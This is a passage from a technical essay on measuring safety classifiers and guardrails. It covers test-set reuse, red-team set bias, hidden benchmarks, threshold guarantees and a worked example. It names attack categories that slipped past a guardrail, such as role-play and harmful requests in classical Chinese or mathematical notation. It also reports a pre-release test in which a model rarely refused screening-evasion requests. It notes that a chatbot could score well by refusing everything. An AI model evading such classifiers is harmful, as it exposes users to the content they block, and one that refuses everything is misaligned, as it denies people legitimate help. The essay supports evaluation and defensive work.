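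The effect of updating the underlying model depends on the classifier's input. A guard model that takes only the user's prompt as input will give the same score whichever model answers, so its error rates still hold. For a probe, a change of hardware seems to matter much less than a change of model. When Shire and Kim ran the same Mistral model on two types of graphics processor, the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its original value.

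A company that rents a classifier may not control when the vendor updates it. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* lists updates to its prompt-injection and jailbreak filter on May 25 and June 22, 2026, and to its filters for harmful content on July 20. A customer who tests over a summer could easily combine results from different versions without noticing.

Graders also change, and some are discontinued. Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, will close after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Anyone who has used it as a grader will need another one, and will have to regrade saved outputs to compare old results with new ones. The code that counts errors can also be wrong. Xiao found that the software for the copying classifier estimated error rates by interpolation instead of counting flagged items. For one version,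 it reported a false-positive rate of 50.0%, when the classifier had flagged 23 of 1,500 benign items, or 1.5%.

The exact wording of the policy matters when the classifier reads it as part of its instructions. Weng and colleagues cite Hu's *Safety-Flag* (2026), in which paraphrasing the policy changed false-positive rates by up to 48 percentage points. Xiao also points out that two identical conversations can require different decisions if only one user has permission to share a piece of information.

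Suppose a developer tests a probe in June and updates the underlying model in August. Running June's prompts through the new model gives a fair comparison of the two versions, as long as the developer changes nothing in response. If the developer resets the threshold on June's benign prompts, those prompts become validation data, and only later benign prompts can give an independent false-positive rate. June's attacks can still provide a detection rate because they didn't influence the new threshold, although attackers wrote them against the old model. If the update instead arrives in mid-June, the developer should report results from before and after it separately, since the month's average would describe neither system.

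## Whether a growing red-team set can serve as a test set

Red teams keep finding new attacks, and developers often add them to the old ones and rescore the whole collection. The combined set is a poor test because most of its prompts have already influenced the classifier. The newest batch can serve as a test, but only once, and only if the developer froze the classifier before collection began.

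Statisticians have studied how often an analyst can reuse one set of data before the results become unreliable. Their methods can make reuse much safer, but they depend on assumptions that don't hold for red-team sets.

### What reuse costs in theory

The simplest safe approach is to test every new version on fresh prompts. The data needed then grows in proportion to the number of choices, so a developer who makes 100 choices needs 100 test sets.

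Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a way to reuse one holdout set many times. The developer never sees the holdout data and can question them only through an algorithm called Thresholdout, which works as follows:

1. It computes a classifier's score on the training data and on the holdout data.
2. If the two scores are close, it returns the training score, so the developer learns only that they are close.
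3. If they are not close, it returns the holdout score with random noise added, and reduces a fixed budget by one.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the cutoff for "close". Because of the noise, swapping one holdout prompt for another would hardly change the probability of any answer, so the developer can't learn the quirks of individual prompts. For large budgets, the data required grow roughly with the square root of the budget, so quadrupling the budget requires about twice the data.

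Dwork and colleagues used random data to show that ordinary reuse of a holdout set can inflate measured accuracy. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. An analyst picked 500 features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from them. Its accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%, although no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new data. When the analyst used Thresholdout instead, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%.

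The guarantee requires far more data than a red team could collect. Suppose a developer wants a 95% probability that the measured detection rates of 100 versions are all within five percentage points of their true values. The first two figures below come from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard worst-case bound, and the last comes from the 2015 theorem.

| How the developer tests 100 versions | Harmful prompts needed |
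|---|---|
| One set, with all versions fixed before anyone sees a score | 1,700 |
| Fresh prompts for each version | 166,000 |
| One set reused through Thresholdout, with a budget of ten | 55 million |

The square root describes only how fast the requirement grows, not its size. Dwork and colleagues note that the settings in their proof are "not intended for direct application", and their experiment used looser settings. Later proofs have better constants, but the main practical lesson is to limit how much a developer learns from each test.

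The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt proposed in 2015, does this for public leaderboards. It publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin. If the margin is one point and five classifiers in turn detect 88.0%, 88.4%, 87.1%, 89.3% and 89.6% of attacks, the leaderboard shows 88.0% until the fourth submission raises it to 89.3%, and the fifth changes nothing. Allouah and Duchi (2026) explain in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that the data required then grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 roughly doubles the requirement. Developers who respond only to clear improvements in effect follow the same rule, which may be one reason reuse has done little harm in practice.

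All of this work assumes a test set of fixed size. Marchant and Rubinstein (2024), in *Adaptive Data Analysis for Growing Data*, proved the first guarantees for a set that grows while the analyst is using it. The analyst can ask new questions as data arrive, and noise again protects the answers. The square-root growth survives, but for questions about averages, such as a detection rate, the error bound includes the term

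2c × n/n₀,

where n₀ is the number of items at the start, n is the number at the end, and c is a constant that trades a tighter bound against a higher chance of failure. For the same c, a set that grows from 1,000 prompts to 12,000 has a term twelve times as large as a set of fixed size.

### Reports with many categories

A safety report usually contains more than one score, such as separate detection rates for weapons, fraud, self-harm and other categories, and readers may care about some more than others. Allouah and Duchi show that this weakens the protection the Ladder provides.

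Suppose one classifier misses 10% of weapons requests and 90% of fraud requests, a second misses 40% of each, and a third misses 90% of weapons requests and 10% of fraud requests. Each has the lowest weighted miss rate under some weighting of the two categories, so each could set a record and reveal something new about the test prompts. The number of possible records can grow exponentially with the number of categories.

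For any fixed number of categories, the amount of data required still grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k. But once the number of categories is a large enough multiple of log k, the amount grows with √k, as fast as it would if the leaderboard answered every question the developer might ask. This holds even if the leaderboard reveals only which model is approximately best.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four public benchmarks for language models. They wrote thousands of random rules for choosing which of two models should answer each prompt, submitted each rule as if it were a new system, and kept the rules that seemed to do well. Their final system took a majority vote of these rules. Since the rules were random, the vote could improve on them only by exploiting quirks of the test prompts. The table compares a leaderboard that shows only record overall scores with one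 that shows the full category results of any system not beaten in every category.

| Average over four benchmarks | Overall score only | Category results |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between reused and held-out scores, in points | 4.14 | 8.36 |
| Trials that produced a false winner | 48.5% | 95.2% |

The gap is the 90th percentile across trials. A false winner is a system that ranks first on the reused prompts but not on the held-out ones. On the benchmark HELM Lite, the attack produced a false winner in 0.8% of trials with overall scores and in 99.2% with category results. No final system ranked first on the held-out prompts in any trial.

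This was a deliberate attack with up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same problem. In the Delft experiment, tuning on the test set added less than two points on average. Still, a developer who reuses a set should be careful about publishing category rates and then choosing by the best weighted average.

Comparing one category at a time is much safer. If each new record must beat the last by at least five points, a single score can set at most 21 records, counting the initial one. Twelve categories judged separately can set at most 241 in total, however many classifiers the developer submits. Checking each category against a fixed limit, such as missing at most 5% of weapons requests, reveals even less. If the developer uses a batch only once, seeing detailed category results does no harm, because no later test relies on the same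 prompts.

### Selection and dilution in red-team sets

These guarantees assume that every prompt is drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. Marchant and Rubinstein leave data that change over time to future work. But attacks change, and many are variants of one another, as in the jailbreak study by Piet and colleagues. Dwork and colleagues have a weaker result that doesn't require independence, but no method of answering questions about old prompts can make those prompts representative of next month's.

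The methods also require that developers never read the test prompts. Developers of safety classifiers usually read them, so adding noise to the published score would do very little to protect the test set.

Moreover, which prompts end up in the set often depends on the classifier. Suppose that classifiers A and B are equally good, and each catches half of a group of 200 borderline attacks. If their errors are independent, the results will look like this:

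| | B catches | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A catches | 50 | 50 |
| A misses | 50 | 50 |

The company is using A, so its red team collects the 100 attacks that A missed. A scores 0% on this set and B scores 50%. Replacing A with B looks like a large improvement, although each catches 100 of the original 200. Retraining A with a different random seed could produce the same false gain. The false gain is smaller if the classifiers tend to miss the same attacks. With a correlation of 0.75 between their errors, B would catch 12.5% of the attacks that A missed.

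Pooling old and new batches causes a different problem, because the old prompts dilute the new ones. Suppose a set contains twelve equal monthly batches, and the classifier catches 99% of the attacks in the first eleven and 60% of those in the newest. The total is

(11 × 99% + 60%)/12 = 95.75%.

The overall catch rate gives little sign that the classifier misses four in ten of the latest attacks. It would still be 90.75% if the classifier missed all of them. As the set grows, the latest attacks affect the overall rate even less. With 24 batches and the same two rates, it would be 97.4%.

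### Testing each batch once

A developer can avoid both problems by keeping the batches separate and giving each a single use as a test:

1. Freeze the classifier, threshold and written policy.
2. Collect a new batch, keeping attacks that the classifier caught as well as those it missed.
3. Label the prompts without looking at the classifier's scores.
4. Score the batch once and report the detection and false-positive rates for that batch alone.
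5. Move the batch into the validation data, or use part of it for training, keeping variants of the same attack together.

This is the fresh-data approach, but it takes much less new data than the theory suggests. The developer can make hundreds of choices using the old batches and needs a new batch only for each finished version. A company that releases a version every month needs twelve new batches a year, which an active red team may produce anyway.

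A batch of red-team prompts can't independently test a fix made in response to it, as with Anthropic's paid red-teaming rounds. June's prompts can show that a fix works on June's attacks, but the repaired classifier's detection rate can't be measured independently until the next batch.

Old batches are still useful for regression checks, which look for attacks that the previous version caught and the new one misses. The developer can run these checks as often as necessary, as long as the report doesn't present the results as estimates of performance on new attacks. It's best to set a limit in advance, for example that detection may not fall by more than two points on any old batch. The developer should measure this drop against the best earlier version, since small losses can otherwise add up over many releases.

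### Small batches and changing difficulty

A monthly batch may be too small for a precise result. If it contains 200 harmful prompts and the true detection rate is 90%, the margin of error is about four percentage points. Developers can combine results from several batches, each scored once by the version that was frozen at the time. Six such batches would give a margin of about 1.7 points, or more if many of the prompts are variants of each other. The combined rate describes the average release over those six months rather than the current one. Many companies will find this more useful, because it measures how well their releases usually detect new attacks.

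Results from different batches also aren't directly comparable, because one month's attacks may be harder than another's. As with public test sets, the developer can estimate the difference by running an old, unchanged classifier on both batches. Item response theory, which test designers use to compare scores on different versions of an exam, provides a way to make the adjustment. In its simplest form, the probability that a classifier catches a prompt is

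P = 1/(1 + e^(b − θ)),

where θ is the classifier's ability and b is the prompt's difficulty. Suppose the old classifier catches 80% of May's attacks and 70% of June's. Its odds of catching an attack have fallen from 4 to 2.33. If a new classifier catches 85% of June's attacks, its odds are 5.67, and multiplying by 4/2.33 gives 9.7, or a detection rate of about 91% on attacks as hard as May's. This treats all the prompts in a batch as equally difficult and assumes that June's were harder for both classifiers to the same degree. That may be wrong if June brought a new kind of attack that only one of them can recognise.

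MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) describes plans to use item response theory for AILuminate, the nonprofit's safety benchmark for chatbots. MLCommons will replace prompts when they no longer distinguish between systems or nearly every system passes them. After each change, it will recompute the balance of difficulty, harm categories and language, and commission new prompts to fill any gaps.

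Keeping the difficulty of a red-team set constant should make scores more comparable, but if attackers are getting better, the scores won't show that more attacks are succeeding. Removing prompts that every system passes also lowers all the scores, even if no system has become less safe. A developer therefore needs a rate adjusted for difficulty to compare versions and an unadjusted rate to estimate current risk.

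A test set of attacks collected against one classifier favours other classifiers. Keeping all attempts, including the unsuccessful ones, removes the most obvious bias, but the deployed classifier is still tested on attacks that people adapted to it. To compare two classifiers fairly, the red team can spend equal effort attacking each and record which one each prompt was aimed at.

Even then, the red-team set should include failed attacks as well as successful ones. Suppose it contains only 100 attacks that A missed and 100 that B missed, and the classifiers are as good as in the earlier example. Each would catch none of its own misses and half of the other's, so both would score 25%. The comparison would be fair, but both scores would be half the true catch rate.

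### A guardrail that retrains itself within a day

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that the security company Sangfor has updated this way since April 2026. Once staff confirm that a new kind of threat is getting through, language models write about 4,000 training examples. The system then retrains and checks the guardrail, and deploys it, repairs it or starts again. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 for the manual process. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without handing them back to staff.

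The paper follows six of these threats. For each, it gives the F1 score of the version that had not yet trained on the threat and of the version that had:

| New threat | Harmful and benign test prompts | F1 before training | F1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in classical Chinese | 1,039 and 898 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| False claims about territory | 2,034 and 1,795 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
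| Dangerous safety advice | 128 and 56 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 357 and 399 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 1,260 and 643 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Harmful requests in mathematical notation | 413 and 497 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

The guardrail's scores average 64 before training and 98 after. Neither average is a good estimate of how it will handle the next attack. Ming and colleagues studied these threats because they were getting through, so 64 is too low for attacks in general, and 98 applies only to threats the guardrail has already been trained on. For a new threat that gets past the current version, 64 is probably the better guide.

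Selection probably accounts for some of the improvement. An appendix describes the test sets as harmful prompts that the guardrail let through and benign ones that it wrongly flagged, plus some benign prompts that staff wrote. This can't be true of all the sets, since the original version caught 97% of the role-play attacks. But it also flagged 67% of the benign role-play prompts, which would be an extremely high rate on ordinary traffic. Part of the drop to 1.7% after training could be the same illusion as replacing A with B.

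Better evidence comes from three sets of attacks that Ming and colleagues took or reproduced from published research, because the choice of attacks didn't depend on the guardrail's mistakes. These sets contain no benign prompts, so their F1 scores can be converted directly into detection rates. Between the original version and the last one, detection rose from 60% to 89%, from 70% to 94%, and from 56% to 86%, so the guardrail did get much better at detecting familiar techniques.

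The test sets also seem to have helped decide which versions to deploy. The system deploys a version if its F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier threat. The version for classical Chinese had an F1 of 92.65 after ordinary training, so the system trained it further. Its F1 then rose to 96.65, the figure in the main results. Ming and colleagues don't describe a separate validation set for this decision. A four-point gain on nearly 2,000 prompts is unlikely to be luck, but the final score is a validation result.

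The set of dangerous safety advice is small, so chance affects its results more. The guardrail's F1 of 99.2 means it missed two of the 128 harmful prompts and flagged none of the 56 benign ones. The true miss rate could be from 0.2% to 5.5%, and the true false-positive rate could be as high as 6.4%.

Ming and colleagues also run every version on the same six public benchmarks, to check whether adapting the guardrail to new threats has hurt its general performance. Average F1 rose slightly, from 85.3 to 86.8, but F1 on OpenAI's moderation set fell from 77.8 to 73.8 in the gambling round before recovering in the next. The check is sensible, but the deployment rule covers only earlier threats, so a fall on a public benchmark would not have stopped a release.

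Sangfor could add a proper test with little extra work. After deploying a new version, it could label a random sample of the following week's traffic, including prompts the guardrail allowed, and report the error rates before using the sample for training. If attacks are rare, the sample would also need extra prompts from the red team, and Sangfor should report the results on those separately.

### AILuminate's practice and hidden prompts

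MLCommons separates tuning from testing much more strictly. According to *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, AILuminate has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 hidden ones in each language, covering twelve kinds of harm. Developers can test on the practice prompts as often as they like, but MLCommons asks them not to train on these prompts. The official test uses the hidden prompts and returns only a grade report, with no list of failures.

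The grades run from poor to excellent. A system is "good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many harmful replies as a reference system, and "excellent" if fewer than 0.1% of its replies are harmful. One overall grade and twelve category grades contain at most about 30 bits of information, while a list of every result would contain up to 12,000. Reporting only the grades serves the same purpose as the Ladder, since it makes the hidden prompts much harder to learn.

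MLCommons balanced the two sets so that a system should score about the same on both, which also makes it possible to check for overfitting. If a system gives harmful replies to 2% of prompts, chance should rarely produce a difference of more than about 0.4 percentage points between the sets. A much better result on the practice prompts would suggest that the developer had trained on them or tuned to them too closely.

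The published descriptions leave some doubt about how separate the sets are. The FAQ describes the open-source demo as a 10% sample of the practice test, but MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes it as a 10% sample of the official test. The second description would mean that 1,200 hidden prompts are public. It is probably a mistake, since the same page lists the official prompts as confidential. MLCommons also describes its online practice test as using a random half of the "full benchmark prompt set", which could mean the practice half or a mixture of practice and official prompts.

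The hidden set protects against selection better than against drift. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the benchmark needed, and MLCommons then divided them into practice and official sets, so both sets come from the same suppliers and the same period. Good results on both show that a system generalizes to similar prompts, but not that it can handle attacks people have invented since. MLCommons acknowledges that AILuminate will become less informative over time. It keeps reserve prompts to replace old ones, but any that suppliers wrote for the original release are as old as the prompts they replace.

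Running the official test also exposes the prompts to the company that operates the model, which could record them, although MLCommons asks companies not to. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot with MLCommons and other organisations to test a Gemini model on confidential benchmarks. The tests run inside a cryptographically protected environment so that the developer can't reuse the prompts. This would allow several tests without contamination, but repeated grades would still reveal some information.

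AILuminate tests a whole chatbot, including any guardrail, and counts harmful replies but not unnecessary refusals. MLCommons acknowledges that a system could score well by refusing everything, although it considers this unlikely. A developer using AILuminate to set a classifier's threshold therefore needs a separate test on benign prompts.

MLCommons plans to record who wrote each prompt and when. If it also recorded when each system was frozen, it could report a separate result for prompts written after that date. The hidden set would then provide a true later test period, at least for systems not already tested on those prompts.

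## A twelve-month example of tuning, testing and reporting

The company and data in this example are invented. The company runs a chatbot and wants a safety classifier that catches as many attacks as possible while flagging at most 0.1% of benign prompts. It has one calendar year of dated prompts.

The company writes down a release rule before anyone looks at the test data. The classifier must catch at least 75% of attacks that use new techniques, and it may flag no more than 28 of 20,000 benign test prompts. A limit of 20 would be exactly 0.1% of the benign prompts, but a classifier with a true flag rate of 0.1% would exceed it 44% of the time by chance. The same classifier would flag more than 28 only about 3% of the time.

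### Dividing the year

| Period | Dates | Benign prompts | Harmful prompts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | January–August | 80,000 | 1,600 from 160 families | Fit 20 variants |
| Validation | September–October | 20,000 | 400 from 40 families | Choose a variant and a threshold |
| Gap | November 1–10 | none | none | Finish labelling, freeze the system |
| Test | November 11–December 31 | 20,000 | 400 from 40 families | Score once |

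The benign prompts are a random sample of live traffic, with at most one from each user, because more prompts from the same user would add little information. The harmful prompts come from the red team and from confirmed attacks. They are grouped into families, which are sets of attacks built on the same technique or template. Each family in this example has ten prompts.

Reviewers need up to a week to label a prompt, so without the gap, developers would still be waiting for October's labels and adjusting the threshold when the first test prompts came in. The gap also keeps a burst of near-identical prompts in the last days of October from continuing into the test period.

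A popular jailbreak can still come back in December after a ten-day gap, so the company assigns each jailbreak family to the period in which it first appeared. The company collected 620 harmful prompts during the test period, but 220 of them used techniques it had already seen. It scores these separately, which leaves 400 harmful prompts in the main test. The main test therefore no longer has the same mix of attacks as real traffic, where old techniques keep returning.

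Reviewers also have to decide which family an attack belongs to. If someone combines an old role-play template with a new way of encoding text, a strict reviewer will put the result in the old family. Putting every such combination in the old family could remove some of the hardest attacks from the test.

### A threshold with a guarantee

The company first uses September's 10,000 benign prompts to set a provisional threshold for each of the 20 variants. It then compares their detection rates on all 400 harmful validation prompts. The best variant catches 84%, which is probably an overestimate because it is the highest of 20 results. The company then sets the final threshold using October's 10,000 benign prompts, which it has not yet used.

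If the threshold flags exactly ten of the 10,000 benign examples, or 0.1%, the true rate will still exceed 0.1% about 58% of the time. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) points out that matching the error rate on a sample doesn't keep the true rate within the limit. The paper proposes choosing the threshold by its rank among the benign scores, which allows an exact calculation of the probability of exceeding the limit.

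Let t be the score that exactly 0.1% of all benign prompts would reach. Nobody knows t, but any threshold below it flags too many people. Suppose the company sets its threshold just above October's fifth-highest benign score, so that it flags four prompts. The threshold can be below t only if the fifth-highest score is too, which means that at most four of the 10,000 prompts reached t. Each prompt reaches t with probability 0.001, so the chance of this is

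Σ C(10,000, i) × 0.001ⁱ × 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0 to 4,

which is 2.9%. The company can therefore be at least 95% confident that the true rate is at most 0.1%. With five flags the chance would be 6.7%, so four is the most it can allow.

| Flagged out of 10,000 | Measured rate | Chance of so few if the true rate is 0.1% | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00% | 0.005% | 0.030% |
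| 4 | 0.04% | 2.9% | 0.092% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 6.7% | 0.105% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 58% | 0.170% |

A smaller sample can also support a guarantee if the classifier flags none of it. The chance of no flags among n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the true rate. For this to be at most 5% when p is at the limit,

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p),

which gives 299 prompts for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) gives the same formula for a system that decides when a simpler model can safely replace a complex one.

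However, collecting more benign prompts can improve detection. With 2,995 prompts, the company would have to set the threshold above every benign score, so a single odd prompt could push it very high. The true false-positive rate would average about 0.03%, well below what the company is willing to accept, and the classifier would miss some attacks that a lower threshold would catch. The average would rise to 0.05% with 10,000 prompts and to 0.08% with 100,000, of which the company could flag 83.

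The calculation is valid only if October's benign prompts did not influence the choice of variant. If the company had used the same 10,000 prompts for both choices, it would need a guarantee that holds for all 20 variants at once. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, takes this approach for every combination of method, threshold and sample size it considers. The simplest version divides the 5% risk equally, leaving 0.25% for each variant. Allowing two flags would carry a risk of 0.28%, slightly over that limit, so the company could allow only one.

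Another common tool, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, is much too loose for this purpose. It limits the largest gap, over all possible thresholds, between the measured share of scores above a threshold and the true share:

P(largest gap > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

With 10,000 prompts and 95% confidence, ε is 1.36 percentage points. Even if the classifier flagged none of the prompts, the inequality would guarantee only that the true rate is below 1.36%, more than 13 times the company's limit. Reducing ε to 0.1 points would take about 1.8 million prompts.

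The inequality is so loose because it has to cover thresholds in the middle of the scores, where sampling error is greatest. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.5 points for a threshold that flags half of them and 0.03 points for one that flags 0.1%. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) uses the inequality in a guarantee for a detector that learns only from safe prompts. The paper reports detection at a 5% false-positive rate, where an error of about a point matters much less than it does at 0.1%.

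Each of these guarantees assumes that later benign prompts are independent draws from the same population as the validation prompts. The guarantees also apply to the true rate, not the count in any one test. A classifier with a true rate of 0.09% would still flag more than 20 of 20,000 prompts about a quarter of the time.

### Forty families, 400 prompts

In early January, once reviewers have labelled the last December prompts, the company scores the test period:

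| Batch | Benign prompts flagged | Attacks caught, new families |
|---|---|---|
| November 11–30 | 4 of 8,000 (0.05%) | 136 of 160 (85%) |
| December | 7 of 12,000 (0.06%) | 184 of 240 (77%) |
| Total | 11 of 20,000 (0.06%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |

The classifier passes. It also catches 213 of the 220 attacks from older families, or 97%. Combining old and new families would give 86%, which is closer to the share it would catch in use if the 620 prompts are typical of real attacks. The 80% rate on new families is a better guide to how well it handles new kinds of attack.

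If the 400 results were independent, the standard error of the 80% would be 2.0 points. But a classifier that catches one prompt in a family will usually catch the others. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) uses a standard correction from survey research, the design effect, which is the factor by which grouping increases the variance:

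design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1),

where B is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. With B at 10 and ρ at 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 400 prompts carry as much information as about 73 independent ones. The standard error is then 4.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 71% to 89%.

More prompts from the same families would hardly help:

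| Families | Prompts in each | Total | Equivalent independent prompts | Standard error at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 73 | 4.7 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 79 | 4.5 |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 133 | 3.5 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 | 2.0 |

A red team that can write 400 prompts should therefore try more techniques rather than more wordings of each. Automated tools make it easy to produce many wordings of a few techniques instead.

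*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which measure the correlation from the results, so the company doesn't have to guess ρ. When families are equal in size, the clustered standard error amounts to the standard deviation of the families' detection rates divided by the square root of the number of families. Here the 40 rates have a standard deviation of about 30 points, which again gives a standard error of 4.7 points.

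If the company treats the prompts as independent, the fall from 85% in November to 77% in December is 2.1 standard errors, which many analysts would call significant. After the correction for families, it is only 0.9 standard errors, and one or two difficult families in December could explain it.

Results for a single kind of harm are even less certain. Suppose 30 of the test prompts concern biological weapons, and the classifier catches all of them. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate would be 9.5% if the prompts were independent, but it is roughly 40% if they come from three families.

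Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a clean test result provides. If a system produces no harmful output on 520 independent prompts, the odds that its harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14, but the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by less than a quarter. For rare failures, Kaur argues, a skilled attack is better evidence than a larger set of prompts. If a red-team campaign would break 90% of weak systems but only 10% of strong ones, a single failed campaign reduces the odds that the system is weak rather than strong by a factor of nine. Those percentages are illustrative, and a company would need a record of past campaigns to estimate its own.

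### Whether to retrain before deployment

By January, the classifier's newest training data are four months old. Retraining the winning variant on the whole year would add 80 attack families from the validation and test periods, and later versions of older attacks. Weekly retraining greatly reduced misses in the jailbreak study by Piet and colleagues, so the benefit of retraining here could be large.

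But the company would then deploy a different classifier from the one it tested. The 80% is the result of training on eight months of data, picking the best of 20 variants and setting the threshold by this rule. It is useful evidence about a classifier built the same way from twelve months of data, but it isn't a measurement of that classifier. The company can't use the November and December attacks to get one, because the new classifier was trained on them.

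The old threshold also stops being valid, because retraining changes the scores. The company can draw 10,000 benign prompts from December's traffic that it hasn't used for anything else, and set a new threshold just above the fifth-highest score. As Shire and Kim note in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, resetting a threshold can carry such a guarantee when the benign prompts come from the population the deployed system will face. Their own resets aimed for the target rate itself, so they had no such guarantee. The company won't know the detection rate until the next test.

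The company could instead retrain the winning variant in early November, before the test, using the data from January to September plus October's attacks. It would then set the threshold on October's benign prompts and test the result. The test would cover the exact classifier that goes live, and that classifier's training data would be up to two months newer. But nobody would have validated the retrained version, so a bad training run might be discovered only in the test.

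When attacks change quickly, retraining after the test is probably still worth it. The company can reduce the risk by running the tested classifier alongside the new one for a few weeks and reading the prompts that the two classify differently.

### Urgent fixes during the test period

On December 3, a new jailbreak spreads on social media, and the classifier misses most versions of it. The company can't leave users exposed until January for the sake of a clean test.

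It trains a small second classifier to recognise this technique and deploys it the same day. The frozen classifier keeps scoring the same traffic, so its test continues as planned. The new jailbreak counts against it like any other jailbreak family. The people writing the fix look at the new jailbreak but not at the other test prompts.

The company can't test the fix on the December prompts that led to it, so it reports a separate detection rate for the combined system on families that first appeared after December 3. There may be only about 20 of these by the end of the month, so a detection rate of 80% would have a standard error of 8.9 points.

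Adding a second classifier can also cause more refusals for ordinary users. If each classifier flags up to 0.1% of benign prompts, the two together could flag up to 0.2%. To avoid this, the company runs all 20,000 benign validation prompts through the new classifier and sets its threshold above the highest score. With no flags among 20,000 prompts, the company can be 95% confident that the new classifier adds at most 0.015 percentage points to the share of benign prompts flagged.

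Anthropic made a fix of this kind in mid-2026. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocked, "in over 99% of cases", the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. In this example's terms, that is a detection rate for one old family, and the rate on new families could be much lower.

### The next round, and a failed test

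In January the company moves every period forward by two months. It trains 20 new variants on data from January to October, uses November and December for validation, leaves another ten-day gap, and tests on January 11 to February 28. By now developers have read the benign test prompts that the old classifier flagged, and may have trained on similar ones. The company therefore sets the threshold on 10,000 fresh prompts from December's traffic, again allowing four flags.

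The new classifier catches 332 of 400 attacks from new families, or 83%. The rate over both rounds, which estimates how well releases built this way handle new attacks, is 81.5% with a standard error of 3.2 points. But the new classifier flags 41 of 20,000 benign prompts, well above the limit of 28. If the true false-positive rate were 0.1%, a count this high would occur less than once in 10,000 tests.

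Most of the 41 were chemistry homework questions. The company launched a school version of its chatbot on January 20, so the benign prompts in the test no longer came from the same population as December's. The guarantee, which had been correct for December's users, did not apply to the new ones.

The company can raise the threshold until the classifier flags only 12 of the 20,000 prompts. By the same binomial calculation, this gives 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is at most 0.1% for traffic like that of January and February. At the new threshold, the classifier catches 308 of the 400 attacks, or 77%. The company can still report this detection rate, but it should add that it has looked at the test results twice. To test the false-positive rate at the new threshold, it needs prompts from March.

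If a classifier misses too many attacks, the repaired version has to wait for another batch to be tested. Even with a fresh batch each time, repeated attempts make it more likely to pass by luck. A classifier that really catches 70% of new attacks would reach the required 75% in about 18% of tests like this one. With three attempts, it would pass at least once about 44% of the time. The company should publish the failed tests as well as the successful one.

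SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a failure that was found and fixed before release. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, received early versions of OpenAI's model on October 26. One version, with the separate biology classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests in a benchmark about evading screening. SecureBio reported preliminary findings on October 30. OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6, and the updated model refused every request on the same task. OpenAI released it on November 17.

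Every version with the full production safeguards had always refused the task, so the classifiers were already compensating for the model's weakness. The second result shows that OpenAI fixed the behavior SecureBio found. It is weaker evidence about other harmful biology requests, because OpenAI knew which task had caused the problem. New requests written after November 6 would have tested the fix more thoroughly, and harmless biology questions would have shown whether the model had just become more cautious about biology in general.

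### What to report

After the first round, the company could publish this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dates | Training January–August; validation September–October; test November 11–December 31 |
| Variants | 20 trained and compared |
| Threshold rule | Just above the fifth-highest score of 10,000 benign October prompts; at most 0.1% flagged, with 95% confidence |
| Attack families | Assigned to the period of first appearance; 40 new families in the test |
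| Times the test was read | Once |
| False positives | 11 of 20,000; by batch, 4 of 8,000 and 7 of 12,000 |
| Detection, new families | 320 of 400, standard error 4.7 points; by batch, 136 of 160 and 184 of 240 |
| Detection, old families | 213 of 220 |
| Changes during the test | Second classifier added December 3; results for the combined system given separately |
| Version deployed | The tested classifier, not retrained, plus the December fix |

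An attacker would learn little from this, because it doesn't reveal the threshold's value, the wording of any attack or the classifier's design. A company worried about showing its weakest month could delay the batch results until it has deployed a newer version.

Counts are more informative than relative changes. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) is about an 85% cut in Fable 5's biology blocks. A cut of that size could lower the block rate from 2% to 0.3% or from 40% to 6%, and biologists would experience these very differently.

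### What developers disclosed in late 2026

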